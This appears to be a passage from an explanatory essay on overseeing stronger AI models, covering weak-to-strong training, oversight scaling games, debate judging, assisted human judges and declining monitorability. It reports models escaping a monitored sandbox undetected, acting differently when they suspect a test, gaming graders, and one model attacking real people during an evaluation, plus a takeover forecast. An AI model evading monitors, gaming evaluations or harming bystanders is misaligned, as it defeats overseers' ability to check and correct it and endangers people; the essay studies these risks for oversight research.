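If the developer trains the model to match the correction, it may learn that this traveller likes trains, that trains are faster, or both. If the developer discards the correction because the model knows more about travel times, the model stays accurate about them but may fail to learn the traveller's real preference.

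Methods that let a strong student overrule a weak supervisor don't distinguish the supervisor's factual mistakes from the supervisor's preferences. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used for their largest students gives the supervisor's label a quarter of the weight and the student's own answer the rest. If a traveller's label gives "train" a probability of 0.9 and the model's own answer is "flight", the training target for "train" is only 0.225. That is an improvement if the question was which is faster and the flight is, but if the question was which to book, it overrides the traveller's own preference.

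A better approach is to correct the traveller's factual mistake and ask again. A traveller who now chooses the flight wanted speed all along, but one who still wants the train, perhaps to work on the way, has a preference that nobody could have inferred from timetables. Both would originally have given the label "train", so a developer who needs to tell them apart has to record what supervisors believe separately from what they want.

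A model that supplies the facts can still steer the choice by getting them wrong, so the traveller needs an independent way to check the two hours. A timetable is enough for that, but someone stating a preference about a medical treatment or a large software project may have nothing comparable to consult.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well a weaker model can check a stronger one. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent that is trying to get past it. From the results they calculated an Elo rating for each model in each role, as in chess:

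overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They proposed a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of capability, a model can't play the game at all, so a little more capability doesn't change its game rating. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, then levels off again. Results from a simple counting game roughly followed this curve.

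The slopes mattered most in the four oversight games. The table gives estimated success rates for an overseer that starts 400 general points below the system it must eventually oversee.

| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Oversight success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden adversary in a group discussion | Helps both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Judging a debate | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
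| Spotting sabotaged code | Helps the saboteur much more than the overseer | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated crisis | Helps the overseer, with little effect on the opponent | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate amounts to almost no oversight, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The other games had far lower success rates, but a random player would almost never win them. Success generally declined further as the gap grew.

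These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate models. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each extra point of general capability adds one point to either side's game rating. Against a system 500 points more capable, the overseer is then 300 points behind:

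| Steps | Overseer's deficit at each step | Success at each step | All steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 points | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 points (a lead) | 54.8% | 16.4% |

Dividing oversight into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail. Nested oversight helps much more in games that strongly favour the overseer. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for oversight tasks where the overseer has the advantage at equal capability and gains more from further improvement than its opponent does.

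The games resemble training only loosely. The researchers prompted models to act as adversaries rather than training them, so no student learned from the overseers' verdicts. A student in ordinary training may make honest mistakes, which could be easier to catch than deliberate ones. But training can find a judge's weaknesses through thousands of small updates, which a prompted model cannot do. The estimates also treat the steps as independent and assume the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

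Low success rates also don't show a crossover. An overseer that stops 10% of attempts could still be better than none, and nobody compared these systems with ones that had no overseer. In the code game, more capable saboteurs did better because more of their sabotage worked, and their working sabotage was no harder to detect. The rates are mainly a reason not to trust a system on the approval of a much weaker model.

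### Relying more on what the model already knows

One response is to ask supervisors for less. If a strong student already has most of the knowledge that a weak supervisor's labels were meant to teach, the labels mainly add errors. People also can't read everything that models now produce during training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe five levels of decreasing human involvement:

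- People judge individual answers.
- People's judgements and answer keys become reusable graders and tests.
- Rewards come from sources that need no human evaluation, such as agreement among a model's own answers.
- Models also generate the tasks and environments they learn from.
- In an idealised final stage, the model, its rewards and its tasks all develop together.

Even at the last level, people may still supply the objectives, safety constraints and independent audits. This division of labour makes sense if supervision has several functions, because people can give up most of the teaching and still say what they want and do some of the checking.

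A model's own judgement is not independent evidence about that model. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to poor calibration, shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on outside evidence. The model may also settle on a concept that is more prominent to it than the one people meant, as in some of the experiments on unsupervised elicitation. At the highest level, the student, its grader and the source of its tasks could adapt to one another while performance on any outside test stalled or fell.

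Relying on the model is therefore easiest to justify for skills that someone can test from outside, at least occasionally, and hardest when the model would have to infer a goal nobody has stated.

### Strengthening the supervisor with a critic

Another response is to give the supervisor help, which might let it evaluate work that it could not have produced or checked alone. For example, a weak supervisor may be unable to find a flaw in a long program, but if a critic supplies an input that makes the program fail, the supervisor only has to check that input.

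*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract pattern puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge heard only from the proposer.

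The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which, like balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones.

| Task | Strong model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
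| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The two small effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, and the researchers consider this estimate more reliable. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right answers as before.

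Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in 16–31% with a critic present. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited, since the first two pairs have nearly the same gap but very different results.

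Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. On the programming problems, a second advocate for the proposer's answer was not an adequate substitute for the critic. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from one answer, one critique and one verdict.

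In the successful pairs, debate raised the judges' scores to within 3 points of the critic's, so the judges probably missed many of the same errors as the critic. Because one model played both proposer and critic, the critic may also have shared some of the proposer's blind spots. Elasky and colleagues tested only the judges' labels and did not train any students on them. It is still unknown whether better labels would delay reward overoptimization.

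### Do assisted people make better judges?

People given AI assistance have done worse than the models in these experiments. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could question an AI model they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model's initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

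Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the model and 71% afterwards, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every initial answer the model gave. The half who first read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, and the other half scored 69%. This difference was not significant overall, though the arguments did help in cases where the model was wrong.

The total combines corrections with new mistakes. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model initially got wrong, or 37.5%, though in 20 of those cases the model had itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. They also missed about 18% of the 576 questions that the model initially got right. If these two rates stayed the same, participants would be more accurate than a model only if its accuracy was below about 68%. This threshold applies to people correcting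 a model's answers rather than to training, and the exact figure is only illustrative because a different model would make different mistakes.

A second study gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The half with suggestions scored 73%, compared with 74% for the half without and 75% for GPT-4 alone.

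Whenever GPT-4 was wrong, experts had judged that at least one of its suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Yet participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. A person who already expects the model to be right may find support for its answer more easily than evidence against it.

Recchia and colleagues offer another explanation for the earlier sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which assisted people outperformed both the model and unassisted people. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the gain may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

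These participants were not professional evaluators, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Better training for judges or stronger critics might help. But a developer can't assume that adding an assistant makes a supervisor more capable. The relevant comparison is between the assisted supervisor's answers and the model's own, counting the errors people introduce as well as those they catch.

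### What can supervisors still check in late 2026?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models before their release, interviewed 25 experts about how oversight might deteriorate for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026). By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

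AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one leading model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. Written reasoning is becoming less informative because models can do more without it. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), cites AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

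In another test, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which it refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

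Models also notice tests. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. To see why this limits supervision, suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test episodes but only 20% of real ones, it would misbehave in 0.4% of test episodes and 8% of real ones.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring this, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity appeared to link awareness of a test to a specific choice. For three earlier Claude models,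 the share was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

A model that suspects it is being tested can still do real harm. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the earlier Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a suspected test is weaker evidence, because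 the model may be behaving well only for the test.

### Limiting training or use to what people can check

The remaining response is to keep training and use within the range where checks still work. A developer might train a model only on tasks with a reliable verifier, or let it act only where someone can inspect the result before it takes effect. Unlike the other responses, this one doesn't require the developer to trust the model's judgement or a critic's.

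Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, argued for caution in a series of lectures in November 2026. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports the concern that this training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is the same problem as reward overoptimization.

Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people cannot stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He also said that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

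This is an expert's forecast, not an experimental finding, and experiments on whether more capable students exploit their judges sooner have had mixed results. But the forecast does not require every stronger student to be worse, because a rare failure could be enough if the system is powerful and nobody notices in time.

In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He argues that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, a company that saw its models going wrong might be unable to slow down, because someone else could have stolen the technology. Such a pause is a broader limit than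 restricting training to tasks people can check, but it would preserve the option of stopping when the checks fail.

The main objection to avoiding tasks that have no exact check is that they include much of what people want models to do, such as creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks with many acceptable outcomes. A company that avoided them would give up valuable uses, while its competitors might not. It is also hard to tell which tasks are checkable, since a supervisor who misses a mistake may believe the task was checkable.

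Limits on a model's use need not cover every task that lacks a perfect verifier. A developer could measure how often supervisors catch realistic mistakes by the current model, and restrict its use where that rate is too low. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.
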